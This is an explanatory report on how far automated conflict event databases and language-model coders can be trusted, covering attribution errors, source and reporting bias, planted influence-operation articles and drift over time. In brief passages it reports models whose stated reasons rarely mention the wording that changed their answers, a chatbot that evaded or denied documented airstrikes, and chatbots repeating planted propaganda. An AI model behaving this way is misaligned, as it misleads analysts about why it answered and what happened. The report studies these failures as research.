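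Stundal and colleagues checked whether each database had recorded at least one attack in each of Colombia's 1,116 municipalities. ICEWS, which is coded by machine, agreed with CINEP in 73.4% of municipalities, and GED, which is coded by people, agreed in 78.5%. Statistical models built on ICEWS and GED predicted the attacks CINEP recorded about equally well. Stundal and colleagues conclude that the machine-coded data were about as valid as the human-coded data. ICEWS placed events less accurately, but it drew on more news sources and so caught some that GED missed.

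Stundal and colleagues' comparison with CINEP's record is the best evidence for machine-coded locations, but it supports a fairly modest claim. At least half of the municipalities had no attacks in CINEP's record, so an empty database would have agreed with CINEP on all of those. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.20 and 0.40 for both databases. Stundal and colleagues also left out ICEWS events that had no named town or whose perpetrator was recorded only as "guerrillas" or "rebels", so they tested some of its more precise records.

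Stundal and colleagues' supplemental appendix gives the counts for ten municipalities where CINEP recorded many attacks. GED recorded at least one attack in nine of them, but ICEWS did so in only four. In Samaná and El Carmen de Bolívar, CINEP recorded 13 attacks each and ICEWS recorded none. In Arauca, CINEP recorded six and ICEWS 17. ICEWS may have counted some attacks there more than once, and it may have placed attacks from elsewhere in Arauca department in the city of the same name. Nationwide, ICEWS recorded more attacks than CINEP, roughly 1,200 to 820, yet it missed places where the FARC had attacked repeatedly.

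The ICEWS team's own evaluation found that the system placed 85% of events below the country level, with 78% accuracy. The appendix defines this accuracy in one passage as placing events correctly within countries, and in another as choosing the right country, which is much easier. Either way, the system put more than one event in five in the wrong place. That error rate may be acceptable for mapping eight years of violence, but not for warning about a particular road.

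### Why a wrong actor matters more than a wrong count

An error about who carried out an attack is harder to correct than a consistent counting error. If a database counts every attack by a country's army twice, an official can still see whether attacks are rising, and an analyst who knows about the fault can halve the total. If the database attributes a single massacre by rebels to the army, adjusting the total can't fix the error, and nothing in the entry shows that it is wrong.

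If a government sanctions or publicly accuses the wrong party, it punishes someone who was not responsible and leaves the responsible party unpunished. It may also find it harder to persuade other governments the next time, when its evidence is good.

Swapping the two actors is especially misleading. If India accuses Pakistan of shelling and the software records Pakistan accusing India, the wrong country appears to be escalating. The number of hostile events between them stays the same, so analysts who track only that total would not notice the error.

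Recording the wrong action can have a similar effect. A battle between two armed groups may be lawful under the laws of war, but a deliberate attack on civilians is not. If software confuses the two, it can record a soldier as a war criminal, or the reverse. Counts matter more for some decisions, such as how much food to send to a region, but most accusations depend on who did what.

### How often older systems got the actor and action wrong

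As described earlier, Hong and colleagues found that GDELT named the wrong participants in nearly half of their sample. ICEWS did better. Raytheon BBN Technologies, which wrote the ICEWS event-coding software, had two people check 500 records in each of CAMEO's 20 broad categories. Average precision was 75.6%, according to the appendix by Stundal and colleagues, and ranged from 58.7% for demands to 88.1% for coercion.

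The software's recall was much lower. It found 34% of the events that human annotators found, or 24% if it also had to match the actors. So it disagreed with the annotators about who was involved in roughly three in ten of the events they both found. The annotators disagreed with each other about the category around half the time, so the low recall partly reflects how hard the task is. When both annotators agreed on an event's actors, the software found the event 49% of the time.

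Machine translation made the record even less accurate. ICEWS translated foreign articles into English before coding them, and in a 2015 test its precision was 74.3% for English articles, 63.4% for Spanish and 61.7% for French. Translation software has improved a great deal since then, but Spanish and French are among the easier languages to translate by machine, and translation is the part of the system that matters most for foreign media.

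Human coders also misattribute events. A 2013 review of GED's records of violence against civilians in Afghanistan found that coders may have blamed the Taliban for attacks by unknown perpetrators in 47% of the cases reviewed. The news reports were often ambiguous, and the coders probably named the most likely suspect. Another review, of Algeria in 1997 and Burundi in 2000, found at least one coding error in 25% to 50% of ACLED's records, compared with 2% to 5% of GED's. ACLED's procedures may have improved since then. But two of the tests of language models below score the models against ACLED's records, so some of the models' apparent errors may be ACLED's.

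### Language models find the action more easily than the actor

Most published tests used small models or models from 2024 and 2025. None of the three tests below included a frontier model from 2026, so their scores probably understate what the best current tools can do. The scores are a better guide to the small open models that an agency might run on its own servers to save money or keep its searches private.

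Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the widest of these tests in *LEMONADE*. They paired 39,786 events from ACLED's 2024 and early 2025 records, covering 171 countries and 20 languages, with a news article for each. A system had to read the article and fill in the whole record, choosing the actors from a list of 10,707 entities that ranged from "Students" to Liwa' Al Hashemiyoun, a Syrian militia active since 2023. Many of these entities have no Wikipedia page, so a model is unlikely to know much about them from its training.

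Semnani and colleagues compared systems given only instructions ("zero-shot") with systems they trained on ACLED's labelled examples ("supervised"). The table gives the best F1 score in each group. The best zero-shot systems all used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the best supervised system was Aya Expanse, a much smaller open model.

| Task | Zero-shot | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | 79.6% | 87.5% |
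| Other details, such as the number killed | 84.6% | 89.0% |
| Actors | 45.7% | 82.7% |
| Whole record | 58.3% | 78.4% |

The scoring was strict. If a system chose the wrong event type, the rest of its record also counted as wrong. An actor had to match the right entry on the list exactly, so choosing a militia's parent organisation would probably score nothing. Even so, GPT-4o was fairly good at recognising what had happened, but much worse at identifying who was involved.

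Training nearly closed that gap, but only for actors that appeared in the training examples. For new actors, Aya Expanse's score fell from 84.5% to 12.6%, and the best score by any system was 30.4%. New actors were rare in the test, so this failure hardly affected the average of 82.7%. A government may care most about new actors, because a new armed group is often the reason it is watching a region.

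One remedy is to keep the list of actors up to date, as ACLED's researchers do. Stronger models should help too. When Semnani and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini, the actor score fell from 45.7% to 27.2%. Training need not take many labelled examples either, since Aya Expanse roughly matched GPT-4o on the whole record with only about 200.

Averages by language can be misleading. The supervised systems were almost perfect at choosing the type of event in Korean, but nearly all the Korean articles were about peaceful protests. A program that always answered "peaceful protest" would have scored 98.8%, above GPT-4o's 85.6%. The results were much weaker in Burmese and Somali, where the articles mostly describe more varied and violent events. Semnani and colleagues conclude that the best models could perhaps assist people who monitor news in many languages, but not replace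 them.

The test also made places easier to find than they are in practice. ACLED's researchers often take a location from maps or field reports, and software that reads only the article cannot recover a village the article doesn't name. Semnani and colleagues therefore relabelled the locations to match what each article supported.

Long documents can also lead to errors about who did what. A single paragraph of a foreign ministry statement may welcome one country's offer, condemn another's attack and announce sanctions on a third. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MDAF*, warn that a language model can attach the actors from one event to another event. Their system, which codes government texts about China, separates the events and names the source and target of each before classifying what happened.

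### A better codebook helps, but the order of its entries matters

The test by He and colleagues measures only whether models can identify the action, not whether they can find the actors. They gave each model a text with the source and target already marked and asked what the source did to the target.

The fuller codebook improved the models' scores much more for fine distinctions than for broad ones. For telling cooperation from conflict, the average macro-F1 was already 0.893 without a codebook and rose only to 0.914 with the fuller one. For sorting events into verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict, it rose from 0.597 to 0.808. The codebook therefore helps most where a government needs to know whether another state has acted or only spoken. For example, its extra rules put "promised aid" under AGREE and "sent humanitarian supplies" under AID.

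However, when He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the fuller codebook, the models changed 21.2% of their answers, although every category and definition stayed the same. Average accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because the models made about as many mistakes as before, but on different records. An agency that tracked only the overall score would miss this, even though about one in five records would depend on the arbitrary order of the codebook.

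He and colleagues also swapped the category names so that, for example, the definition of a protest appeared under MOBILIZE. The models should have followed the definitions, but their scores ranged from 0.064 to 0.191. This suggests they relied heavily on what the names usually mean. However, parts of the instructions still used the old names and may have confused the models, which weakens this evidence.

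The specialised system that scored 0.824 was also a language-model method, but an older one. It turned the codebook into short statements, such as "one actor threatened another", and tested whether the article supported each one. A hand-built decision tree then determined whether the act had happened, or whether someone had only promised or ended it. The system scored 0.19 higher than the best result from any general model, a larger gain than the better codebook produced. An agency with one fixed codebook may therefore do better with a specialised tool than with longer instructions for a small general model.

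### Battles recorded as attacks on civilians

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, studied errors that can directly affect who gets blamed. They asked six models to sort 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into ACLED's six categories, which include battles and violence against civilians. Four were general open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Muki and Owolabi had fine-tuned the other two (trained them further) on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

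In Cameroon, Google's Gemma labelled 62 of 339 battles (18.3%) as violence against civilians, but never made the opposite mistake in 362 real attacks on civilians. Meta's Llama made the same one-sided error in 10.3% of battles. An official using these models would overestimate how often armies and rebel groups attacked civilians. The two fine-tuned models made only one to three errors in each direction, and their overall accuracy was 94% to 97%, compared with 62% to 79% for the general models.

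Those scores probably overstate how well the models would do on news articles, because the models read ACLED's own notes on each event instead. ACLED's researchers write the notes, so the wording may hint at the category they chose. The fine-tuned models were also trained on notes in the same style, and they may do worse on a local newspaper or a rebel group's statement.

Muki and Owolabi then added loaded phrases to the descriptions. In Cameroon, "violating human rights" changed 66.7% of answers, but that was only four out of six. The Nigerian results are more reliable. Adding "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of 114 answers and "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, while neutral edits changed 4.4%. In Cameroon, the effect of these two phrases was not clearly different from that of neutral edits.

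An unprovoked attack by one armed group on another is still a battle, so the word "unprovoked" should not change how a model classifies it, even if the word is informative. This matters for foreign media because governments and rebels choose their words to assign blame. If those words change a model's answer, a side that issues more press releases can shift the record without any change in what happened. The fine-tuned models mostly gave the same answer whatever the wording.

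When an added phrase changed the answer from Mistral's model, the model's stated reason also changed 81.2% of the time, but it mentioned the phrase in only 8.3% of cases. An analyst who read the explanation would usually not learn that the phrase had changed the answer.

Adding worked examples to the instructions had mixed effects. With five examples, Llama made its two kinds of error equally often. OLMo, another open model, did fairly well with three examples, but with five it labelled 11.2% of battles as attacks on civilians.

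Fine-tuning did not remove every difference in how the models treated state and non-state actors. The abstract says that, for Nigeria, models "legitimized" state actors 36.5% more often "in identical tactical contexts", but the results do not quite support this. The largest gap for the fine-tuned models was 31.7 percentage points. It measures how often the models used the label "violence against civilians" for each group, not how often they were wrong. The events were also not matched, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between what soldiers and insurgents did.

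Mistral's model was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise a real attack on civilians in Nigeria when the state carried it out than when a non-state group did. The gap was 6.6 points for the fine-tuned Llama and 4 points, small enough to be chance, for the other fine-tuned model. In Cameroon, that other model wrongly labelled state actions as attacks on civilians 8.4 points more often than it did the actions of non-state groups. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the bias, but a ministry would still need to check each country separately before using such records to decide whom to blame.

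## Whose reports does the system read, and who is missing?

The errors described so far happen when software misreads an article, but some events never reach the software, because nobody wrote about them or because the system doesn't collect the outlet that did. Schrodt (2015) suggests in *Event data in forecasting models* that whether an incident leaves any written report is probably the biggest filter between what happens and what a database contains. One incident may produce hundreds of reports while another produces none and so never enters the database.

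For a clash to become a record, a reporter has to hear about it, censors have to let the report through, and an editor has to think it worth publishing. The system then has to collect that outlet and handle its language. The losses compound from stage to stage. Suppose 100 clashes take place in a remote province. Reporters hear about 50, censors allow 40 of the reports, editors publish 20, and the system collects 12. In the capital, which also has 100 clashes, reporters hear about all of them, censors allow 80 reports, editors publish 60, and the system collects all 60. An official's map of these records would show five times as much fighting in the capital, even though every record was correct.

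### Why some events go unreported

Reporters can't work in many of the places where fighting is heaviest, so they often depend on people who can reach them by phone. Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared media reports of attacks in Afghanistan with the military's own records and found that the media were more likely to report an attack if it happened within mobile phone coverage. Other researchers had found more recorded violence in the parts of Africa with mobile coverage, and some of that difference may reflect better reporting.

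Öberg (2025), in *Measurement Sophistry*, describes how local journalists sell stories to national and international outlets, which take them only if they think their own audiences will care. These outlets readily take reports of deaths in a large war, but a small protest about a local issue often appears only in the local paper. Local papers report smaller events in more detail, but their readers and their reporting are more likely to favour one side. A system that collects only from the big agencies therefore misses small events, while adding local papers brings in more partisan accounts.

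Censorship removes some reports. Reporters also avoid subjects they know will get them into trouble. In Mexico, journalists often leave out the name of the gang behind a killing because they can be killed for naming it. A database may still record the killing, but without a perpetrator.

Censored media can also add events that never happened. Schrodt, who compiles a dataset of atrocities by hand from mainstream news, found that purely false reports were very rare there and much less of a problem than missing ones. He makes an exception for media under government control, and cites Russian coverage of Ukraine, which contradicted Ukrainian, European and American accounts. Officials who monitor a controlled press therefore have to worry about invented events as well as missing ones.

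Editors also favour certain kinds of event. Meetings and press conferences are easy to cover, and violence attracts readers. Schrodt notes that coverage is much less consistent for events between these extremes, such as drawn-out negotiations and low-level conflict. These are often what a foreign ministry wants to follow. Foreign reporting in English also thins out in December, when many journalists are on leave.

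Each outlet's choice of events is regular enough for software to predict. In *Selection Bias in News Coverage*, Bourgeois, Rappaz and Aberer (2018) used the kind of method that recommends films to viewers, with about 9,500 news sources as the viewers and the events in GDELT during five weeks of 2016 as the films. The software learned which events each source tended to cover, and they used those patterns to pick a set of sources with more varied coverage. An agency could use this method to choose which sources to collect. But the researchers dropped events that fewer than five sources had covered, so their study can't show how to find the events that are easiest to miss.

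### How much a single news agency misses

Bagozzi, Brandt and colleagues (2018), in *The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias in Machine- and Human-Coded Data*, tried to measure these losses and find out whether software loses more than people do. They relied on the fact that two agencies covering the same region should mostly report the same events if neither misses much.

Their first case was state repression in Africa in 2012 and 2013, meaning arrests, the breaking up of protests, killings and similar acts. For each country and month, they checked whether a database had recorded any repression from Associated Press (AP) reports and any from Agence France-Presse (AFP) reports. SCAD, a human-coded database of social conflict, had 44 country-months with repression from AP and 76 from AFP, but only 21 appeared in both. With so little overlap, there were probably many more that neither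 agency reported.

The statistical model they used, which Cook and colleagues developed in 2017, estimates how likely each agency was to miss repression and corrects the overall picture accordingly. It lets that likelihood vary with a country's wealth, its population and how much the agency writes about it on other subjects. The agencies were more likely to miss repression in countries they wrote little about, whether people or software had coded the reports.

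Bagozzi and colleagues then checked the corrected estimates against an independent measure of how well governments protect human rights. The correlation was −0.593 for SCAD and −0.590 for ICEWS, negative because more repression means less protection. They conclude that machine-coded data are as valid as human-coded data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both sets of estimates were calculated using each country's wealth, population and level of democracy. Those shared inputs alone could produce similar estimates from two quite different databases.

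The second case, Colombia, is more informative because it uses CINEP's detailed record of the conflict. Bagozzi and colleagues looked at attacks on civilians by rebels and paramilitaries in each municipality and year from 2000 to 2009. CINEP recorded at least one attack in 1,029 of these 11,220 municipality-years. The counts below come from the study's *Supplemental Appendix for The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias*. EFE is the Spanish news agency.

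| Database and agency | Municipality-years with an attack | Of these, also in CINEP | Share of CINEP's 1,029 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS, from Reuters | 117 | 31 | 3% |
| ICEWS, from EFE | 228 | 65 | 6% |
| GED, from Reuters | 81 | 43 | 4% |
| GED, from EFE | 161 | 72 | 7% |

These figures are for one agency at a time, so they are little guide to how much the complete databases miss. Reuters and EFE supplied only 41% of the ICEWS events and 48% of the GED events. But human coders and software did almost equally badly with the same agencies, so most of the loss must have happened before coding, and better software can't recover attacks that an agency never reported.

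All four versions agreed with CINEP in 90% or 91% of municipality-years. An empty database would have scored 90.8%.

The table also shows a weakness in the statistical model, which assumes that an agency can miss an event but never adds a false one. In about three-quarters of the municipality-years where ICEWS recorded an attack, CINEP recorded none. Some of these attacks may be real ones that CINEP missed or defined differently, but others are probably coding errors of the kind described earlier. The model would treat each error as a real event that CINEP missed, and so overestimate the amount of violence.

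### Which outlets the system collects

An article can pass all these filters and still be missing because the system doesn't collect its outlet. GDELT says it monitors broadcast, print and web news across the world. Kwak and An (2016), in *Two Tales of the World*, compared GDELT with Event Registry, another large news database, on the first day of each month from March to December 2015. They found that 99.9% of GDELT's documents came from the web and the rest from BBC Monitoring, a service that follows broadcasters and newspapers abroad.

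GDELT and Event Registry used very different sources. GDELT collected from 63,268 websites and Event Registry from 20,754, but only 13,867 were in both. Their lists of the ten most productive sites had none in common. One list begins with the Daily Mail and Reuters, and the other with a Spanish-language site and a German one, but the article's text and captions disagree about which list belongs to which database. GDELT had between 2.3 and 6.4 times as many articles a day, but it lacked 13.4% of the busiest tenth of Event Registry's sites.

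On an average day, GDELT had articles in 64 languages and Event Registry in 14, but the ten most common languages were the same in both. These included Italian and Turkish but not Hindi or Bengali. A system that covers fewer languages depends on somebody else to translate. POLECAT covers seven, so it picks up a story from a Burmese newspaper only if another outlet repeats it in one of those languages.

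The number of articles an outlet publishes doesn't show how many people it reaches. The busiest tenth of sites supplied 79% of GDELT's articles, while half of all sites supplied four articles or fewer each. Among the top 100 sites, Kwak and An found almost no link between how much a site published and how much traffic it got. If a database counts every article equally, a little-read site that publishes constantly can affect the totals more than a national newspaper.

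Despite these differences, GDELT and Event Registry ranked countries similarly by number of articles, with a correlation of 0.867. This agreement is more reassuring about which countries the press writes about than about where things are happening, because both databases may reflect the same view among editors about which countries matter. Comparing the two databases would not reveal gaps in coverage that they share.

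El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, similarly compared GDELT with CC-News for the first half of 2023. CC-News is the news section of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages whose text has been used to train many language models. Each database had about 100 million articles, but only 5.4% of the websites appeared in both. The real overlap may be larger, because the comparison may have counted some sites as two. In the published lists of top sites, some CC-News addresses begin with "www" but none of GDELT's do, and the six sites that appear in both top hundreds all lack it.

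CC-News also contained 92,000 pages from the sportswear company Nike, mostly product announcements, and pages from pornography sites, so the size of a news archive may overstate how much journalism it contains.

### Why adding sources can add errors

Collecting from more outlets to fill gaps in coverage helps human coders, because they can compare several accounts of an incident, discard the doubtful ones and write one record. Schrodt argues that adding outlets can make automated coding worse, because software usually codes each article separately.

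Suppose the software's errors are independent and it chooses the right category for 80% of articles, roughly the precision Schrodt gives for the ICEWS coder.

| Articles about one incident | Chance of at least one correct record | Expected number of wrong records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 1 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 4 |

After the first few articles, extra ones hardly improve the chance of a correct record, but the number of wrong records keeps growing at the same rate.

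Removing duplicates can raise the proportion of errors. A common filter keeps only one record per day for each combination of actor pair and event type. If 20 articles report the same event and the system codes 16 of them correctly, the filter reduces those 16 records to one. If the four wrong records fall into three different categories, the filter keeps one of each, and three of the four remaining records are wrong.

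Requiring a minimum number of sources doesn't solve this, since it favours reprinted stories. Schrodt suggests grouping articles about the same incident before coding them, but Gu and colleagues' test showed that this is still difficult to automate.

Schrodt also compared ICEWS, which used about 200 sources, with an unpublished dataset that relied only on the BBC's summaries of foreign broadcasts. The typical correlation between their weekly counts was about 0.45, which he calls surprisingly high and takes as a sign that large numbers of sources add less than people expect. But a correlation of 0.45 means the two datasets shared only about a fifth of their variation, so an analyst who switched from one to the other would often get a different picture of the same week.

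A system that reads more sources records more events. In Colombia, ICEWS recorded attacks in 228 municipality-years from EFE alone and in 308 from EFE and Reuters together. The two agencies overlapped in only 37. Some of the 80 that Reuters added were probably errors. An extra outlet is most useful where the existing ones report little. If an agency's sources cover 10% of the clashes in a province, a local paper that independently covers another 10% nearly doubles the number the agency finds. In a capital where 20 outlets already report every large protest, another outlet adds mainly duplicates and errors.

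### The benchmarks have gaps too

Researchers often test automated systems against ACLED or another human-coded database, but these databases also depend on someone having reported the event. Croicu and Eck, cited by Öberg, compared ACLED's records for Darfur, in western Sudan, with those of the international peacekeeping mission there. None of the troop movements the peacekeepers recorded appeared in ACLED. Troop movements can precede an attack, yet a warning system could match ACLED perfectly and still miss all of them.

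Human-coded databases also differ in what they count. ACLED recorded 6,739 civilians killed in Mexico in 2021, more than in any other country, while GED recorded 28. Those 28 were about 0.15% of all the deaths GED recorded in Mexico, which implies a total of around 18,000 or more, against roughly 8,300 in ACLED. GED treats fighting between cartels as a conflict between armed groups, and it counts a group's attacks on civilians only if they kill at least 25 people in a year. An official asking where civilians are in most danger would rank Mexico first using ACLED and far lower using GED.

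The Philippines shows a similar gap. In 2020, ACLED recorded at least 901 civilian deaths there and GED recorded 37. ACLED includes killings in the government's campaign against drugs, many by vigilantes with links to the police, while GED mostly leaves these killings out.

ACLED's researchers argue that narrow definitions hide real violence. Öberg replies that they judged the other databases against their own, and that a database of civil wars is better because it leaves out other kinds of violence. Each side is defending its own product, since Öberg directs the programme that produces GED. ACLED's broader definition is probably more useful for a travel warning, because a traveller is in danger whether or not the gunman belongs to an organised group, but GED's is the better choice for deciding whether a country is in a civil war.

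This also limits what language models' test scores can show. A model that reproduced every ACLED record would have 100% recall in tests like Semnani and colleagues', but its recall of actual events would be lower by an unknown amount.

### What a language model already knows about a country

Language models add another source of bias. Unlike a word-list program, a language model has already learned something about countries such as Myanmar and Israel from its training text, and far more has been written about some countries than others.

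Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared coverage of 22 countries between January 2020 and February 2026 by dividing the number of news articles about conflict in GDELT by the number of events in ACLED. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, which is 224 times as many, calculated from unrounded ratios. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, 1.1 million, but it also had so many events that its ratio was only 4.2. All seven countries that Nemkova classes as under-covered are in sub-Saharan Africa or Asia.

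The exact ratios are less reliable than the pattern. Nemkova describes the articles as English-language but mentions no language filter, and only 36% of GDELT's articles in early 2023 were in English. GDELT also mislabels many ordinary articles as conflict. ACLED probably misses more events in countries with few journalists, so the true gap could be wider.

Nemkova then asked two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, to predict whether deaths in a country would rise by more than 30% over the following 30 days. The models received only the country's name and the dates. Llama predicted such a rise in all 210 cases from the under-covered countries, but it happened in only 53. GPT-4o predicted no such rise in any of the 120 cases from the four most heavily covered countries and missed all five that happened, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model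 that used recent deaths and events, but not the country's name, did better overall, with an F1 score of 0.40 against 0.37 for Llama and 0.33 for GPT-4o.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the statistical model had recent figures, while the language models had only a country's name and a date and could do little more than guess from its reputation. The second test is more informative. Nemkova gave the language models ACLED's event counts for the previous three months, and their scores fell to 0.25 for Llama and 0.17 for GPT-4o. But the question was about deaths, not events, so the counts may have misled the models.

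The results show that a model can give the same answer about a country every month, whatever is happening there, and an official who saw only one month's forecast couldn't tell. The study doesn't prove that thin news coverage caused these errors. Countries such as Myanmar and Somalia are also among the most violent, and a model might answer yes for that reason. Newer models may do better.

The language of the question can change the answer too. Steinert and Kazenwadel, in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish ones. The estimates were about a third lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people under attack. The model was also sometimes evasive or denied that the strike had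 happened. Current models are much stronger, and a tool that retrieves reports doesn't have to rely on the model's memory for a death toll. But the underlying cause is that newspapers in the two languages give different accounts, and a better model doesn't change that. A ministry that searches only in Turkish will get the Turkish press's version.

### Reports planted on purpose

Foreign governments, or people working for them, arrange for some reports to be published. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two such campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose operators had used ChatGPT. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6 and that few score above 2, but OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

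The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) identifies one as the Middle East Monitor in Britain, which had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a firm working for hire, and did not identify the client.

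Few readers commented on these articles or shared them, so they may have persuaded hardly anyone. But monitoring software collects articles whether or not people read them. A tone score or a language model could count a hundred articles in a dozen outlets as many independent opinions, particularly if the system gives those outlets the same weight as others of their size.

The Russian campaign tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, mainly in Latin America. Its operators appear to have controlled a think tank called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center presented itself as a research platform on Indian communities in Latin America. Its local staff wrote most of its publications themselves, apparently without knowing who they were working for. Software that detects AI-written text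 would therefore have flagged few of them.

Some of the campaign's fabrications led to real news. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. A monitoring system would be right to record the denial, but each report of the denial also repeated the rumour.

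The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish outlet then wrote about it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The Peruvian report was accurate about what took place, but the deception concerned who had arranged the event, and an event record has no field for that.

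OpenAI found that the Russian operators sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused, so their own reports are poor evidence of how much they achieved. OpenAI can also investigate only campaigns that use its products. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had already described another campaign, in which Russian accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel.

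Other campaigns rely on volume. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, published millions of articles in 2024, most of them copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time.

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, later found a much lower rate. The four chatbots they tested repeated false claims in 5% of answers and cited the network's sites in 8%, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The two tests used different questions and chatbots, so the true rate depends heavily on what a user asks. Both are more than a year old, and neither tested a government monitoring tool.

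Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite these sites mainly when reliable reporting on a subject is scarce, rather than because the network has altered the models themselves. If they are right, planted stories pose the greatest risk in places that get little press coverage. A false report about Paris competes with thousands of genuine ones, but if a search for news from a remote district returns three articles and two come from such a network, a language model has little else to summarise.

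## Why can a trend change when the world has not?

A monitoring system that misses half of a country's protests can still be useful to a government, as long as it always misses half. The totals will be too low, but they will still rise when protests rise. If the share it misses changes, the trend will be wrong too. This is drift, a change in a system's output caused by changes in its sources, software or model rather than by events. On a graph, drift looks the same as a real change in events.

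Leaving duplicates aside, the number of records in a month is roughly:

records = events × coverage × recall ÷ precision

Coverage is the share of events that appear in at least one report the system receives. Suppose a country has 100 protests every month. With coverage of 50%, recall of 60% and precision of 75%, the system lists 40 protests. If coverage rises to 60%, recall rises to 70% and precision falls to 70%, it lists 60. Protests appear to have risen by half, although there are still 100 a month and none of the three percentages changed by more than ten points.

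Such changes commonly happen because the set of sources grows or shrinks, the operators change the software or the codebook, the newest data are still incomplete, or somebody replaces the underlying language model.

### The set of sources changes

In the 2013 workshop slides *GDELT*, Schrodt warned that the database's news sources changed significantly over time and that its base level of events grew exponentially after 2002. In 2019 the ONS still described GDELT's scope as constantly evolving.

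ICEWS had the same problem in its early years. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward 2014), a forecasting study funded by the CIA through the Political Instability Task Force, plots all 18.5 million ICEWS events by month from 1991 to 2013. The monthly count breaks sharply in 1996, probably because of a technical change in the source of the stories. It then grows exponentially as more news becomes available online. From 2001 it is roughly level, because the ICEWS team corrected for the growing number of stories.

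Only 2.5 million of the events date from the ten years before 2001, so the database has about five times as many events a year after that date as before it. On a graph of the whole series, the world would appear to become far more turbulent around the turn of the century. Beger and colleagues started their own data in 2001 to avoid this.

As each database later took in many more stories, ICEWS's event total stayed fairly stable while GDELT's grew too, because the two were built for different purposes. ICEWS is meant to be a chronology of what happened and GDELT a catalogue of every report, according to *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison*, a Predictive Heuristics blog post by Ward on his team's work.

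A level trend line does not prove that the event counts are accurate. Beger and colleagues treat it as a good sign because they assume that about the same number of events happen from one year to the next. That assumption is reasonable over a few years for all events together, but not for one type of event in one country, which is what a foreign ministry usually watches.

### Why dividing by volume can still mislead

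The usual remedy is normalisation, or dividing the count by the total number of articles. Suppose a system finds 200 protest reports in 10,000 articles one year and 400 in 25,000 articles the next. The count has doubled, but the share has fallen from 2.0% to 1.6%. Two officials could therefore use the same database to report opposite trends in protest.

The share would be the better guide if the new outlets covered the same subjects as the old ones, but the extra 15,000 articles may come from business sites that ignore most marches or from local papers that report every one. The table shows three ways to reach the same total in the second year.

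| Second year | Original outlets (10,000 articles) | New outlets (15,000 articles) | All outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New outlets rarely cover protests | 300 reports (3.0%) | 100 reports (0.7%) | 400 reports (1.6%) |
| New outlets cover fewer than the old | 200 reports (2.0%) | 200 reports (1.3%) | 400 reports (1.6%) |
| New outlets cover more than the old | 100 reports (1.0%) | 300 reports (2.0%) | 400 reports (1.6%) |

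Protest coverage in the original outlets may have risen by half, stayed the same or halved. An official can't tell which from the overall share, but can find out by following only the outlets that the system collected in both years. This works well over a year or two, but less well over decades, because papers close and those that survive change what they cover.

Kalev Leetaru, GDELT's co-creator, faced this problem in May 2014, when he asked in *Foreign Policy* whether the Arab Spring had set off a worldwide wave of protest. He had more than 2.4 million protest records from January 1979 to April 2014, according to Wilson Quarterly's *What a ‘Moneyball’ style analysis tells us about the Arab Spring*. The Dish's *Not Your Father's Global Uprising* (2014) quotes his method. He divided each month's protests by all the events GDELT recorded that month, which he said corrected for the growth of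 the media and the imperfections of computer coding, and smoothed the result with a 12-month moving average. By this measure, protest activity rose by 25% from January 2011 and stayed high, but remained below its level through most of the 1980s.

Jay Ulfelder, a political scientist who specialises in forecasting, replied on his blog about a week later. He argued that dividing by all events may not account for changes in the nature and mix of news coverage, as opposed to its amount.

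The dispute is about which other events were in the denominator. If GDELT's sources for the 1980s mostly reported major political events, and its later sources also reported large numbers of routine meetings and trade deals, the protest share would fall even if people protested just as often. A war can have the same effect, because thousands of records of fighting in one country reduce the share for protests everywhere. Dividing by all events corrects for coding errors only if they inflate protests and all other events by the same proportion throughout.

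Ulfelder's objection weakens the comparison with the 1980s much more than it weakens the evidence for a rise in 2011. The comparison relies on sources that changed over thirty years. The rise began within a few months, when the mix of sources probably changed little, and there is plenty of other evidence that people were protesting.

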